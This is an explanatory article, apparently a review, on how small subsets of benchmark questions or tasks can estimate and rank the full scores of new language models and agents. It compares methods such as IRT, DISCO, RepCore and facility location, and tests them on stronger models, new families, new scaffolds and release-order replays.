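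Anchor Points did much worse here than in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, even though both used its weighted average. This may be because Bowyer and colleagues had only 30 source models, while Zhang and colleagues had between about 40 and 224. With fewer weak models, more questions have identical results because every model failed them, and clustering groups those questions together. If 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions end up in one cluster, a single anchor determines 30% of the score. A strong model that can solve half of those 300 questions then gets either all 30 points or none, an error of 15 points either way. If most strong models solve that anchor, their estimated scores are all too high, but their order changes little. That would fit the results, in which the gap more than doubled but tau fell only from 0.744 to 0.687.

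When the target models were stronger, AIPW did best on every measure, but its lead over plain random sampling was always within the margin of error. Using it as a precaution also gives a larger gap than mRMR++ if the new models turn out to be similar to the old ones (2.4 points against 1.5).

### Model similarity

Strength is not the only way in which a new model can differ from the source models. Two models with the same accuracy may get different questions wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how often a target model and a source model agree, meaning that both get a question right or both get it wrong, and compared this with the agreement their accuracies alone would produce. If the two accuracies are *p* and *q* and the models' errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

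$$c_{\text{exp}} = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

With *c*<sub>obs</sub> as the agreement actually observed on the full benchmark, the similarity of the two models is

$$\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A target model's similarity score is its chance-corrected agreement with each source model, averaged over all source models. For example, models with accuracies of 80% and 70% would agree on 62% of questions by chance. If they agree on 81%, their chance-corrected agreement is (0.81 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62), or 0.5. A value of zero means that two models agree only as often as expected by chance.

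They then divided each model's estimation gap by √(*p*(1 − *p*)), the standard deviation of its results on single questions, because scores near 0% or 100% are easier to estimate with any method. They calculated how this adjusted gap correlates with similarity. For almost every method except plain random sampling, less similar models had larger adjusted gaps. With regression on random questions, the correlation was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks. The link is consistent but not necessarily strong, since a correlation of −0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation in the adjusted gap.

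AIPW showed the same pattern on ImageNet. With 50 images, it had a smaller average error than random sampling with 100, but a larger error for the target models least similar to the source models. Its predictions for those models were too poor to make up for using half as many images.

The measure doesn't fully separate a difference in kind from a difference in strength. A model with 90% accuracy and one with 40% can agree on at most half of the questions, even if the stronger model solves everything the weaker one does. Chance alone would produce 42% agreement, so their similarity can't exceed 0.14. A much stronger model will therefore count as dissimilar even if it is conventional. The measure also requires the new model's results on the full benchmark, which the subset is meant to make unnecessary. A tester could estimate the similarity from the subset, but 50 answers would give only a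 rough estimate.

### Whether the test is too harsh

*DISCO* (2025), which selects the questions on which source models disagree most, objects that splitting models by performance creates "an artificial stress test", and splits them by release date instead. In normal use, a tester has results from both the best and the weak existing models, and many new releases are no better than last year's best. The extrapolation split removes the strong source models and every ordinary target, and leaves a performance gap between the remaining source and target models.

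Removing the strong source models makes regression look worse than it would in normal use. In the earlier example, the source models' scores had a standard deviation of 8 points. With the same average but a standard deviation of 15, the slope would rise from 0.64 to 0.86, and the estimate for the 75% model would be about 5 points too low instead of 12.6.

The gap between the groups matters less. In the milder test by Bowyer and colleagues, the weakest 70% of models were the sources and the strongest 30% were the targets, with no models left out between them. The estimation gap of mRMR++ fell from 10.5 points to 7.6, and its tau rose from 0.511 to 0.586. The estimation gap for similar models was 1.5 points, so the milder test removed about a third of the extra error. The 7.6 points that remained were still about five times the error for similar models.

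Zhang and colleagues also ran a test on ImageNet with source models randomly selected from those below 80% accuracy. Regression still beat plain random sampling for target models in that range, but its estimates became much worse for target models above it. Results can therefore differ between ordinary new releases and record-breaking ones in the same experiment, and averaging over both would hide the failure.

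In *Learning More from Less* (2026), a pool of source models of varied strength gave better estimates than a pool of only weak or only strong ones. The method groups questions by the internal activity they produce in the source models, and fits its predictor to each target model's own answers. With ten source models and 30 questions, averaged over five benchmarks, the varied pool gave an estimation gap of 4.9 points and a Spearman's rho of 0.868. The weak pool gave 5.5 points and 0.799, and the strong pool gave 9.2 points and 0.778. The range of strength in the pool seems to matter more than the average. The small increase in error with weak source models also suggests that a predictor fitted to the target model's own answers is less fragile than one fitted only to the source models' scores.

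Zhang and colleagues defend the harsher split by arguing that a main purpose of benchmarks is to identify new models that are better than all earlier ones. Good performance on ordinary releases gives little assurance that a method will work for that purpose. The argument is weaker for a developer comparing versions of a model during training, when results from similar models are available. Bowyer and colleagues recommend their method for that kind of use.

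The split may even be too easy a test in one respect. Some of the strongest models on a leaderboard may be larger versions of weaker models in the source pool, with similar training data and similar mistakes. A new kind of model could be harder to predict than these targets, even with a smaller lead in accuracy. But for a new release that is only slightly better than the best source model and built in much the same way, the error would probably be well below the 13.6 points that Zhang and colleagues found for regression.

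## Experiments with new model families, close variants and new agent software

A new model may come from a developer whose models were not used to choose the subset. Even if it is no stronger than the source models, its training may give it unusual strengths and weaknesses, so Bowyer and colleagues tested this case separately. They removed every model by one developer, used 30 of the remaining models to choose 10% of the questions in each of six benchmarks, and used the removed models as targets. They did this five times, once each for Qwen (58 or 59 models, depending on the benchmark), Meta's Llama (20), Google (20), IBM Granite (19) and 01.AI (19).

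| Method | Gap, similar models | Gap, new family | Tau, similar models | Tau, new family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, plain average | 2.8 | 2.7 | 0.745 | 0.741 |
| AIPW | 2.4 | 2.5 | 0.741 | 0.731 |
| gp-IRT | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.774 | 0.738 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 3.4 | 4.2 | 0.714 | 0.689 |
| Best of 10,000 draws, pairwise | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.773 | 0.763 |
| mRMR++ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.814 | 0.798 |

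The share of model pairs that mRMR++ put in the right order fell from 90.7% to 89.9%, which is within the margin of error, and its estimation gap didn't grow. Its tau had fallen sharply, to 0.511, when the targets were stronger than the source models.

Scores are easier to predict for an unfamiliar family of ordinary ability than for a model that beats every source model, because they lie inside the range that the predictor has already seen. In the earlier regression example, the estimate for a model at 75% was 12.6 points too low. For a new model that scores 44% on both the subset and the full benchmark, it would be only 1.4 points too low. Questions that every source model failed also matter less, since an ordinary model from a new developer will probably fail most of them too. If the new family is unusually good at algebra but unusually bad at history, the two errors partly cancel, whereas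 the errors for a model that beats every source model at nearly everything all go in the same direction.

The test may be easier than it looks. The leaderboard appears to name families by developer, so a model that another company built on Llama could have stayed among the sources when Meta's own models were removed. Source models were also drawn only once for each family, so it is hard to tell whether a poor result comes from a difficult family or an unlucky draw.

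### Models of nearly equal ability

Developers often compare models that are close in ability, such as two versions of one model or two competing models of the same size. A small subset often can't distinguish them, even if both are conventional.

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured how close two models can be before this happens. They grouped pairs of target models by the difference in their full scores, in half-point steps, and counted how often the subset ordered each pair correctly. The minimum detectable accuracy difference (MDAD) is the smallest difference at which the subset was correct at least 80% of the time. Most of their experiments used 300 source models and 50 targets, with 50 random splits.

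With 10 questions, no method could reliably order models less than 3 points apart on MMLU. The limit was 3.5 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the same exam, and 6 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Anchor Points could reliably detect the smallest differences. On MMLU, the clustering method from tinyBenchmarks needed a difference of 12.5 points, and random sampling needed 20. With 250 questions, the smallest difference that could be reliably detected fell to 2 points or less on all three benchmarks, and random sampling did about as well as the other methods.

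With 1,000 questions, Anchor Points was the worst method. At that size, 47% of its clusters on MMLU-Pro contained a single question, while the largest tenth contained half the benchmark, so a few answers received much of the weight.

Ranking two similar models reliably takes many questions. Suppose only model A is right on 11% of questions and only model B is right on 9%, so A is 2 points better. In a random sample of 250 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 2.8 points, and A scores higher about 76% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 350 questions. If A were 4 points better and the models still disagreed on 20% of questions, about 90 would be enough.

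Adding more source models can't remove this limit. Going from 10 source models to 300 usually helped less than slightly increasing the number of questions.

Yauney and colleagues also compared 32 models with 8 billion parameters each, all trained to follow instructions. Most scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 questions, every selection method had an MDAD of 5 points or more, and 51% of the pairs were no more than 5 points apart. The order a subset of that size gives for those pairs is less than 80% reliable. Even with 1,000 questions, most methods could not reliably order the 21% of pairs within 2 points of each other.

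Small subsets are better at identifying the best model than at ordering mid-ranked models. The top 8B model differed by more than 5 points from two thirds of the others, while a mid-ranked model differed by that much from only a third.

Versions of a single model may be even more alike. If two versions give different results on only 5% of questions, a random sample of 25 questions has a 28% chance of including none of those, and the versions would then tie.

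### New scaffolds for agents

With agents, the software around the model, called the scaffold, changes as well as the model. Ndzomga studied whether a subset still works for new scaffolds, using eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. The largest set of results came from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks. Its leaderboard listed 101 agents built on 23 scaffolds, and each agent had attempted every task five times. The other seven benchmarks came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Each had results for 13 to 38 agents on only two scaffolds, mostly with one attempt per task.

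The proposed rule keeps tasks that 30% to 70% of past runs solved. By the IRT formula, these tasks are the most informative, and even those with solve rates of 30% or 70% give 84% of the maximum information. The plain average over these tasks ranks the agents, and a ridge regression estimates their scores on the full benchmark. On benchmarks other than SciCode, the rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. On the six benchmarks with cost data, this would save about $447 for a typical agent.

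Ndzomga split the agents in five ways and never used the test agents to choose tasks. The table shows averages over benchmarks, with the best-performing selection method for each benchmark. R² is the share of the variation in full scores that the estimates explain. It is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for estimates no better than predicting the average score for every agent, and negative for worse ones.

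| Test agents | Rho | Tau | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time, sources share its scaffold | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| One agent at a time, sources use any scaffold | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| A random fifth of the agents | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| All agents with one scaffold, sources use others | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Each new agent in order of submission, sources are earlier agents | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

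The last split on Terminal-Bench covered 51 agents that arrived in the three and a half months after the October 2025 launch. These agents used 17 scaffolds that were not in the original batch.

These results are better than a tester could expect because the best method was picked afterwards. Averaged over all the selection methods, rho was 0.87 and R² was 0.50 for a new scaffold, while rho was 0.85 and R² was 0.52 for the split by time.

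Ndzomga concludes that rankings hold under a new scaffold even when score estimates fail. A possible reason is that a scaffold raises or stretches most agents' scores in a similar way, which changes the scores but not the order. It is also hard to build a scaffold that lifts a weak model above a much stronger one. Bandel and colleagues' comparison of five agent designs and five models fits this explanation. According to *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), the choice of model explained more of the variation in overall performance than the agent design did, although the design still mattered for any given model.

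The low R² values are weaker evidence that new scaffolds make score estimates worse. The random split had the lowest R² of all, even though its test agents resembled the source agents. On the smaller benchmarks, a fifth of the agents is only three to eight agents. R² also depends on how far apart their scores happen to be. With a typical error of 3 points, R² is 0.91 if the test agents' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, but 0.44 if the standard deviation is 4 points.

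### The rule against simpler and more elaborate choices

For comparison, Ndzomga used a greedy search, which repeatedly adds the task that most improves the regression's estimates for held-out source agents. As another baseline, Ndzomga drew the same number of tasks at random, 100 times. The table gives rho averaged over the splits.

| Benchmark | Agents | Tasks kept | 30–70% rule | Greedy | Random, average | Random, worst |
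|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 101 | 39 of 89 | 0.980 | 0.988 | 0.980 | 0.962 |
| GAIA | 32 | 77 of 165 | 0.946 | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.872 |
| USACO | 13 | 81 of 307 | 0.938 | 0.886 | 0.924 | 0.700 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 28 | 20 of 50 | 0.920 | 0.881 | 0.903 | 0.695 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 26 | 27 of 50 | 0.944 | 0.834 | 0.860 | 0.708 |
| CoreBench Hard | 38 | 14 of 45 | 0.901 | 0.869 | 0.780 | 0.588 |
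| Online Mind2Web | 22 | 86 of 300 | 0.921 | 0.612 | 0.808 | 0.543 |
| SciCode | 24 | 4 of 65 | 0.736 | 0.753 | 0.364 | −0.189 |

Greedy search did best on Terminal-Bench, which had results from 101 agents, and very badly on Online Mind2Web, which had 300 web-browsing tasks and results from at most 22 agents. With so many tasks to choose from and so few agents, the search can pick a subset that fits those agents by chance and doesn't work for new ones.

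Other methods that need detailed information about each task have similar trouble. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) calculated how similar questions were by fitting IRT to the results of only 18 models, and the similarities often changed a great deal with a different group of models. A pass rate is much easier to estimate. If 25 unrelated agents attempt a task that half of all agents can solve, the observed rate falls outside the 30–70% band only about 4% of the time.

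The rule breaks down on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, because only four of its 65 tasks fell inside the band. With one attempt at each task, only five scores are possible, so many of the 24 agents must tie. Ndzomga left SciCode out of the main results for the rule and advises widening the band when it contains fewer than 10% of a benchmark's tasks.

Choosing the easiest tasks worked almost as well as the rule, with an average rho of 0.894 against 0.910. On several benchmarks the two methods chose nearly the same tasks, because most of the other tasks were very hard. Choosing the hardest tasks gave only 0.638. Ndzomga therefore attributes most of the rule's success to dropping the hardest tasks, which nearly every agent fails. Dropping them works as long as new agents fail them too, but a much stronger agent may differ from its rivals mainly on those tasks. Ndzomga also warns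 that a large jump in capability can make the chosen tasks obsolete. The Terminal-Bench results cover only a few months of progress.

### Why the rankings agree so well

The rho values are high partly because the tasks in the subset also count toward the full score. Under the 30–70% rule, they make up between 30% and 56% of it, again excluding SciCode. By comparison, 100 MMLU questions make up less than 1% of the full MMLU benchmark.

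The size of this effect depends on how consistent agents are across tasks. Suppose every pair of tasks has the same correlation *r* across agents, and results vary equally on every task. The average over *k* random tasks then has an expected correlation with the average over all *N* tasks of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{r+(1-r)/N}{r+(1-r)/k}}$$

On Terminal-Bench, the average correlation between tasks was 0.30. For a subset of 39 of the 89 tasks, the formula gives an expected correlation of 0.98 with the full benchmark, the same as the average rho of the random subsets. Under the same assumptions, the correlation with only the 50 tasks left out would be 0.95, so the overlap adds little. On Online Mind2Web, the average correlation between tasks was only 0.03. For a subset of 86 of the 300 tasks, the expected correlation is 0.90 with the full benchmark but 0.79 with only the tasks left out, so much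 of the apparent agreement comes from the subset's tasks also being in the full benchmark.

The high correlation between Terminal-Bench's tasks also suggests that its agents differ widely in ability. Most of its 5,050 pairs of agents are probably far enough apart that any reasonable subset would rank them correctly. As with the 8B models, a high rho for the whole leaderboard does little to help someone choose between two agents whose scores are a point or two apart.

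Terminal-Bench is the only one of the eight benchmarks with many scaffolds, so it provides the best evidence that rankings hold for new scaffolds. But random subsets of the same size did as well as the rule on average, and even the worst of the 100 random draws had a rho of 0.962. The result supports using fewer tasks on this benchmark but gives no particular reason to prefer tasks of medium difficulty.

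Leaving SciCode aside, the rule had its largest advantages on Online Mind2Web, CoreBench Hard and TAU-bench Airline. It also protects against an unlucky random draw, which matters to a tester who will draw only once. However, each of these three benchmarks has only two scaffolds, so "a new scaffold" means the other one, often running the same models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that most models on most of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's benchmarks have results with more than one scaffold. USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, is an exception, and estimates of how results there carry over to other scaffolds are very uncertain. All but one of its agents in Ndzomga's data used the same scaffold, so the new-scaffold split was impossible.

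### Successive versions of one agent

Unlike a leaderboard's maintainers, someone developing a single agent wants to check whether each change to the model, the prompts or the scaffold has raised or lowered the agent's success rate. Software engineers call such a check a regression test.

Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, looked for subsets suited to this use. Their method groups tasks by how many earlier runs solved them and gives each group a proportional share of the subset. Within each group, it picks the tasks on which the agent behaved most typically. To find these, it takes the step-by-step record of each attempt, removes words such as "passed" that reveal the outcome, and converts the rest into a list of numbers that reflects its content. It then keeps the tasks closest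 to the group's average. The subset's success rate is used directly as the estimate for the full benchmark, without a fitted formula, so the errors come from the choice of tasks.

They tested three kinds of change:

- **None:** 45 repeated runs of the coding agent OpenHands with the same model, on 3,188 tasks.
- **A new model or new settings:** six OpenHands runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.
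- **A new scaffold:** seven runs on the same 500 tasks, with five scaffolds and several models.

For the second and third kinds, they put the runs in date order, chose tasks using some of the earlier runs, and estimated the success rate of every later run. They repeated this on 1,000 artificial benchmarks, each made of 250 of the 500 tasks and ranging from very hard to very easy. In the table, the typical error is the root-mean-square error on the median artificial benchmark. The largest error is the worst error over all later runs, and for random methods it is taken from a typical draw. All errors are in percentage points.

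| Subset | Choice of tasks | New model, typical | New model, largest | New scaffold, typical | New scaffold, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Random | 10.9 | 20.2 | 10.5 | 21.8 |
| 5% | Random within pass-count groups | 7.5 | 14.4 | 6.3 | 14.3 |
| 5% | Most typical behavior within groups | 6.8 | 12.9 | 5.9 | 13.8 |
| 10% | Random | 7.3 | 13.8 | 7.2 | 15.0 |
| 10% | Random within pass-count groups | 5.0 | 9.6 | 4.2 | 9.6 |
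| 10% | Most typical behavior within groups | 4.3 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| 30% | Random | 3.7 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| 30% | Random within pass-count groups | 2.5 | 4.9 | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| 30% | Most typical behavior within groups | 2.3 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 4.9 |

Most of the improvement over random sampling came from the pass-count groups, which need no records of behavior. They cut the typical error by about a third for a new model, by about 40% for a new scaffold, and by half in the repeated runs of an unchanged agent.

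The behavioral records helped further when only the model or its settings changed. With a new scaffold, they helped slightly for subsets of 5% and 10% but not for subsets of 20% or 30%. This is plausible because a new scaffold can change how an agent approaches a task without changing which tasks are hard.

In the new-model experiment, results differed between two runs on 21% of tasks on average, mostly because newer models solved tasks that older ones had failed. But the artificial benchmarks that were hardest in the oldest run were also the hardest in later runs, so a subset with the right mix of easy and hard tasks could still track the average score as models improved.

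This also explains why the 30–70% rule would suit a developer less well than a leaderboard. Suppose an agent solves 90% of the easy tasks, 50% of the medium ones and 10% of the hard ones, and half the benchmark is easy, with the rest split evenly. Its full score is 60%, but its average on the medium tasks is 50%. A leaderboard can rank agents without those two numbers matching, but a developer who wants to estimate an agent's full success rate from the medium tasks would need a correction formula.

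Choosing the tasks by a fixed rule also avoids the most misleading samples that random selection can produce. In one case, random sampling within the groups picked 12 tasks, and a later run with Kimi K2 solved all of them. This gave an estimated success rate of 100%, when the true rate was 43%. The behavioral method estimated 42%.

The 1,000 benchmarks all reuse the same 500 tasks and the same six or seven runs, so they provide weaker evidence than 1,000 independent benchmarks would. Ayyad and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap makes their significance tests too optimistic.

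The errors are also large compared with the changes developers usually want to detect. In a 25-task subset, each task is worth 4 points, so an update that improves the full score by 2 points may not change the subset score. But a fixed subset that overstates every version's score by the same amount still gives the right difference between versions. The experiments measured the error in each run's success rate, so they don't show how often a subset would correctly show that an update is an improvement.

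## Replays of model history in order of release

Ayyad and colleagues put the runs of one coding agent in date order to test whether tasks chosen on early runs still worked for later ones. Researchers can do the same with a whole leaderboard. They pick a past date, use only models released before it to choose a subset and fit a predictor, and then estimate the scores of models released afterwards. Those models' full scores are already on record, so the errors can be measured immediately.

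Replays come in two designs. A frozen cutoff fixes the subset and the predictor at a chosen date, so the test shows how well a published subset works on later models. In a growing pool, each new model joins the source models after its turn as a target, so the test shows how well the estimates work if someone keeps refitting the predictor. For a target from December 2025, a subset frozen in January 2024 relies on models nearly two years older, while a growing pool includes models from the month before. Ndzomga's time split for agents used a growing pool.

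Growing the pool takes more compute, because each new model must first be run on the full benchmark. *DISCO* reports that a full MMLU run of a 32-billion-parameter model takes 8.5 hours on one high-end chip, compared with 0.07 hours for 100 selected questions.

### Questions on which models disagree

*DISCO* used MMLU results from a public leaderboard and split the models at a fixed date, January 13, 2024. About 385 models appeared before that date and 40 after it. The models ranged from 1.3 to 72 billion parameters.

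The method chooses questions by how much the source models' answers differ. If model *m* gives option *c* the probability *f*, and the question has *C* options, its disagreement score is

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\max_m f^m_c$$

Suppose two models answer a question with four options. If both give the first option a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, the score is (0.9 + 0.1)/4, or 0.25. If one model reverses these probabilities, the score rises to (0.9 + 0.9)/4, or 0.45. The 100 questions with the highest scores form the subset. The score doesn't use the correct answer, so a question that every source model gets wrong can still enter the subset if the models pick different wrong options. The mRMR algorithm would not select such a question.

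To predict a new model's full score, the method joins the model's probabilities on all 100 questions into one list, called its signature, and shortens the list with principal component analysis. A random forest then predicts the score from the shortened list. Each of the forest's many decision trees sorts the source models into groups with similar signatures and returns the average full score of the group that the new model falls into, and the forest averages these results. A simpler version averages the full scores of the source models with the nearest signatures.

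The researchers ran the replay five times, drawing 346 source models and 36 targets each time. The table gives the average estimation gap in points and Spearman's rho as a percentage.

| Choice of 100 questions | Predictor | Gap | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Plain average | 2.85 | 93.3% |
| Random | gp-IRT | 2.42 | 93.6% |
| Clustering on right-or-wrong results | gp-IRT | 1.93 | 92.9% |
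| Clustering on IRT values | gp-IRT | 3.13 | 90.2% |
| Most disagreement | Nearest signatures | 1.23 | 97.0% |
| Most disagreement | Random forest | 1.25 | 98.0% |

An earlier run with all the models separates the effects of the predictor and the choice of questions. On random questions, replacing the plain average with signatures and a forest cut the gap from 3.45 to 1.81 points but raised the rank correlation only from 91.6% to 93.3%. Switching to the questions with the most disagreement then cut the gap to 1.07 points and raised the correlation to 98.7%. Most of the improvement in score estimates therefore came from the predictor, while the choice of questions accounted for most of the improvement in ranking.

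The method did equally well on image classifiers. With 100 ImageNet images and a cutoff in April 2023, it had a gap of 0.63 points and a rank correlation of 96.9%, compared with 3.03 points and 65.2% for random sampling.

The five MMLU draws share one cutoff, so they show how the result varies with the models drawn, not the date. The leaderboard that used this version of the exam closed in June 2024, so the targets probably cover less than six months. Age made no difference over that period. When the researchers took every tenth model as a target, regardless of date, the rank correlation was 98.6%.

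They also split the same models by ability:

| Targets | Source models | Random questions, plain average | Most disagreement, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every tenth model | The rest | 92.1% | 98.6% |
| Newest tenth | The rest | 91.6% | 98.7% |
| Strongest tenth | The rest | 89.8% | 98.1% |
| Strongest 30% | Weakest half | 87.4% | 89.2% |

In the third row, every target model is stronger than every source model, but the weakest target leads the strongest source by only 0.07 points. In the last row, that lead is 8.18 points, and the method's advantage over random sampling nearly disappears. Some of the drop occurs because the strongest models have closer scores, which makes them harder to rank. Random sampling also did worse for this reason.

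The loss of accuracy in estimated scores must be larger than these correlations suggest. A random forest only averages source models' scores, so it can't give a new model a higher score than the best source model's. With a lead of 8.18 points, every estimate would be at least about 8 points too low, even if the models were ranked perfectly.

*DISCO* calls this last split unrealistic and adds that occasional full runs of new models would keep the source pool from falling so far behind. That doesn't help a subset that nobody maintains. The method also had larger errors for models whose confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right (a correlation of 0.49), so a training method that changes models' confidence could increase its errors even without a jump in ability.

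### When only a few models have been tested

*DISCO* used hundreds of source models, but a new benchmark may have complete results for only ten. The method's rank correlation on MMLU was 78.7% with ten source models and 84.4% with 30. Averaging scores on random questions, which requires no source models, gave 91.6%. The method overtook this baseline at some point between 30 and 100 source models.

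*Learning More from Less* introduces a method for this situation, called RepCore, which draws more information from each source model than whether its answers were right:

1. Run the source models on every question, and record each model's internal activity in its last layer as it finishes its answer.
2. Train a small neural network to compress that activity into 32 numbers that predict whether the answer is correct.
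3. Average these numbers over the source models, cluster the questions by them, and keep the question nearest the center of each cluster.
4. Run a new model on those questions, and fit a line that relates its results to the share of source models that solved each question. Use the line to predict its results on the rest.

Only the source models need to expose their internal activity, so the target can be a closed commercial model.

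Step 4 lets the estimate rise above the range of the source models' scores. Suppose a strong new model solves every question that all source models solved and 60% of those that none solved. Its line is 0.6 + 0.4*x*, where *x* is the share of source models that solved a question. If the source models average 50%, the estimate for the new model is about 80%. The line still depends on roughly the same questions being hard for the new model as for the source models.

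The main experiments drew ten source models at random instead of by date. With 20 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, RepCore had an estimation gap of 4.7 points and a rho of 0.872, compared with 6.0 points and 0.815 for random questions. With 50 questions, RepCore's lead was smaller. Its gap was 3.2 points and its rho was 0.938, compared with 3.7 points and 0.917 for random questions. Anchor Points, which had only ten right-or-wrong results per question to cluster on, had a gap of 14.4 points.

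### Choosing whole benchmarks

A developer may also want to run a new model on five benchmarks and estimate its scores on fifty others. The table of results then has one column per benchmark, often with large gaps, because few models have been run on every benchmark. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) compared ways of choosing the five. Each comparison used linear regression to predict the missing scores from the correlations between benchmarks among the source models.

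Smola recommends an objective called facility location. If *A* is the set of selected benchmarks and *R*<sub>ij</sub> is the correlation between benchmarks *i* and *j*, its value is

$$F(A)=\sum_{j}\max_{i\in A}\,\max(R_{ij},0)$$

Each benchmark contributes to a sum its highest correlation with any selected benchmark, so a selected benchmark contributes 1. The algorithm repeatedly adds the benchmark that raises this sum most. The result is always at least 63% of the best possible sum, but this guarantee covers correlations among the source models, not predictions for new models. A similar objective, explained variance, instead measures how much of each benchmark's variance the selected benchmarks jointly predict.

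Smola illustrates the idea with three near-identical chemistry tests, two other tests, a slightly noisy average of those two, and an outlier that correlates with nothing. Suppose the chemistry tests correlate at 0.95 with each other. Each of the two other tests correlates at 0.2 with chemistry and 0.7 with the average, and the average correlates at 0.28 with chemistry. Facility location picks a chemistry test first. Adding the average next would raise the sum by 1.72, with 0.72 from the average itself and 0.5 from each of the two tests it combines. Adding the outlier instead would raise the sum by 1, and adding a second chemistry test would raise it by 0.05.

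Selecting for entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, picks the outlier second because it is the test that the first pick predicts worst. But running the outlier gives no information about any other test. The first version of the paper recommended mutual information, another measure from information theory. Smola withdrew that advice after finding that mutual information's apparent advantage over entropy came from rounding errors that broke a tie.

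For the replays, Smola selected benchmarks using only what a tester could have known at a cutoff, then kept the selection fixed. On data from the research group Epoch AI, this meant removing benchmarks that did not yet exist. The table gives R² for predicting new models' scores on the unselected benchmarks from five selected ones. HELM Lite is a collection of language tests from Stanford, and MTEB tests embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. The last column gives facility location's average R² when the same models are split at random.

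| Data and cutoff | Old models | New models | Facility location | Explained variance | Random choice | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Lite, first release | 30 | 61 | 0.718 | 0.581 | 0.382 | 0.694 |
| MTEB, March 2026 snapshot | 263 | 57 | 0.734 | 0.727 | 0.647 | 0.784 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard 2, January 2025 | 2,593 | 1,888 | 0.736 | 0.723 | 0.655 | 0.698 |
| Epoch AI, July 2024 | 83 | 194 | 0.882 | 0.286 | 0.588 | 0.365 |
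| Epoch AI, January 2025 | 119 | 158 | 0.635 | 0.682 | 0.511 | 0.409 |
| Epoch AI, July 2025 | 164 | 113 | 0.462 | 0.481 | 0.341 | 0.417 |
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | 194 | 83 | 0.441 | 0.719 | 0.410 | 0.408 |

Facility location beat a random choice in every row. On the Epoch data, however, whether facility location or explained variance did better depended on the cutoff, partly because the two were tested on different models. At the July 2024 cutoff, 65 new models had a score on at least one of the five benchmarks chosen by facility location, but only 12 had a score on any of the five chosen by explained variance.

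### A shift that all new models share

Oddly, facility location predicts later Epoch models much better than it predicts randomly chosen ones, with an R² of 0.882 against 0.365. This is probably because this R² compares the errors with those from guessing the old models' average, and new models scored far above that average.

Suppose old models averaged 40% on a benchmark, while new ones average 70% with a standard deviation of 5 points. A predictor that gives every new model 70% has a mean squared error of 25. One that gives every new model the old average has a mean squared error of 30² + 5², or 925. Measured against the old average, the first predictor's R² is 1 − 25/925, or 0.97, although it doesn't distinguish between new models. Measured against the new models' own average, its R² is zero.

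Smola recalculated the results in this second way. Facility location's R² fell to 0.515 on MTEB and 0.371 on HELM Lite, where it was 0.31 below its value on random splits. Before the correction, the HELM Lite replay had shown no loss. At the January 2025 cutoff on the Epoch data, R² fell from 0.635 to −0.963, so the squared errors were almost twice as large as they would have been if the new models' average had been the prediction for every new model. No other method had an R² above zero there. The uncorrected figure is still suitable for someone who wants to know roughly how high new models score, but anyone comparing new models with each other needs the corrected one.

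### Families that the source pool has never seen

Smola also removed one model family at a time and predicted it from the others. On MMLU's 57 subjects, facility location's average R² fell by only 0.02, to 0.899. On MTEB it fell by 0.147, to 0.621, and results for individual developers ranged from 0.318 for Jina AI to 0.868 for Minish Lab.

These losses arose because the correlations behind the predictions fitted some families badly, and had little to do with the choice of benchmarks. Without the removed family, facility location picked the same five MMLU subjects, and its picks on MTEB barely changed. This result is less encouraging than that of Bowyer and colleagues, whose method lost almost nothing on a new family when it selected single questions. The MMLU figure may also understate the loss because some models built on a removed family stayed in the source pool, as may have happened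 in Bowyer and colleagues' test.

### Refitting after every release

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) uses a growing pool of published scores. As of May 2026, the pool covered 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with scores for 23% of the model-benchmark pairs. Developers publish such scores anyway, so enlarging the pool requires no extra runs.

Their predictor, BenchPress, first converts each percentage score *s* to ln(*s*/(100 − *s*)), which spreads out scores near 0% and 100%, and puts all benchmarks on a common scale. It then estimates the converted score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

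$$\hat{x}_{mb}=\mu+a_m+c_b+u_m\cdot v_b$$

Here *μ* is the overall average, and *a* and *c* are how far the model and the benchmark, respectively, lie above or below it. The last term adjusts for particular strengths, using two numbers per model and two per benchmark.

In the replay, BenchPress estimated the scores of 27 models released after DeepSeek-R1, up to GPT-5.1. For each model, it used only the scores of models released earlier and a few of the model's own scores, drawn at random. The median absolute error for a typical model was 9.20 points with one of its own scores known, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

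Part of that improvement is automatic, because known scores count as predictions with zero error. If a target has 25 published scores and ten are known, the median error is the 13th smallest of the 25. Ten of those errors are zero, so the median is the third smallest of the 15 real prediction errors. With only one known score, it is the 12th smallest of 24. The reported median would therefore fall as more scores become known, even if the predictions didn't improve.

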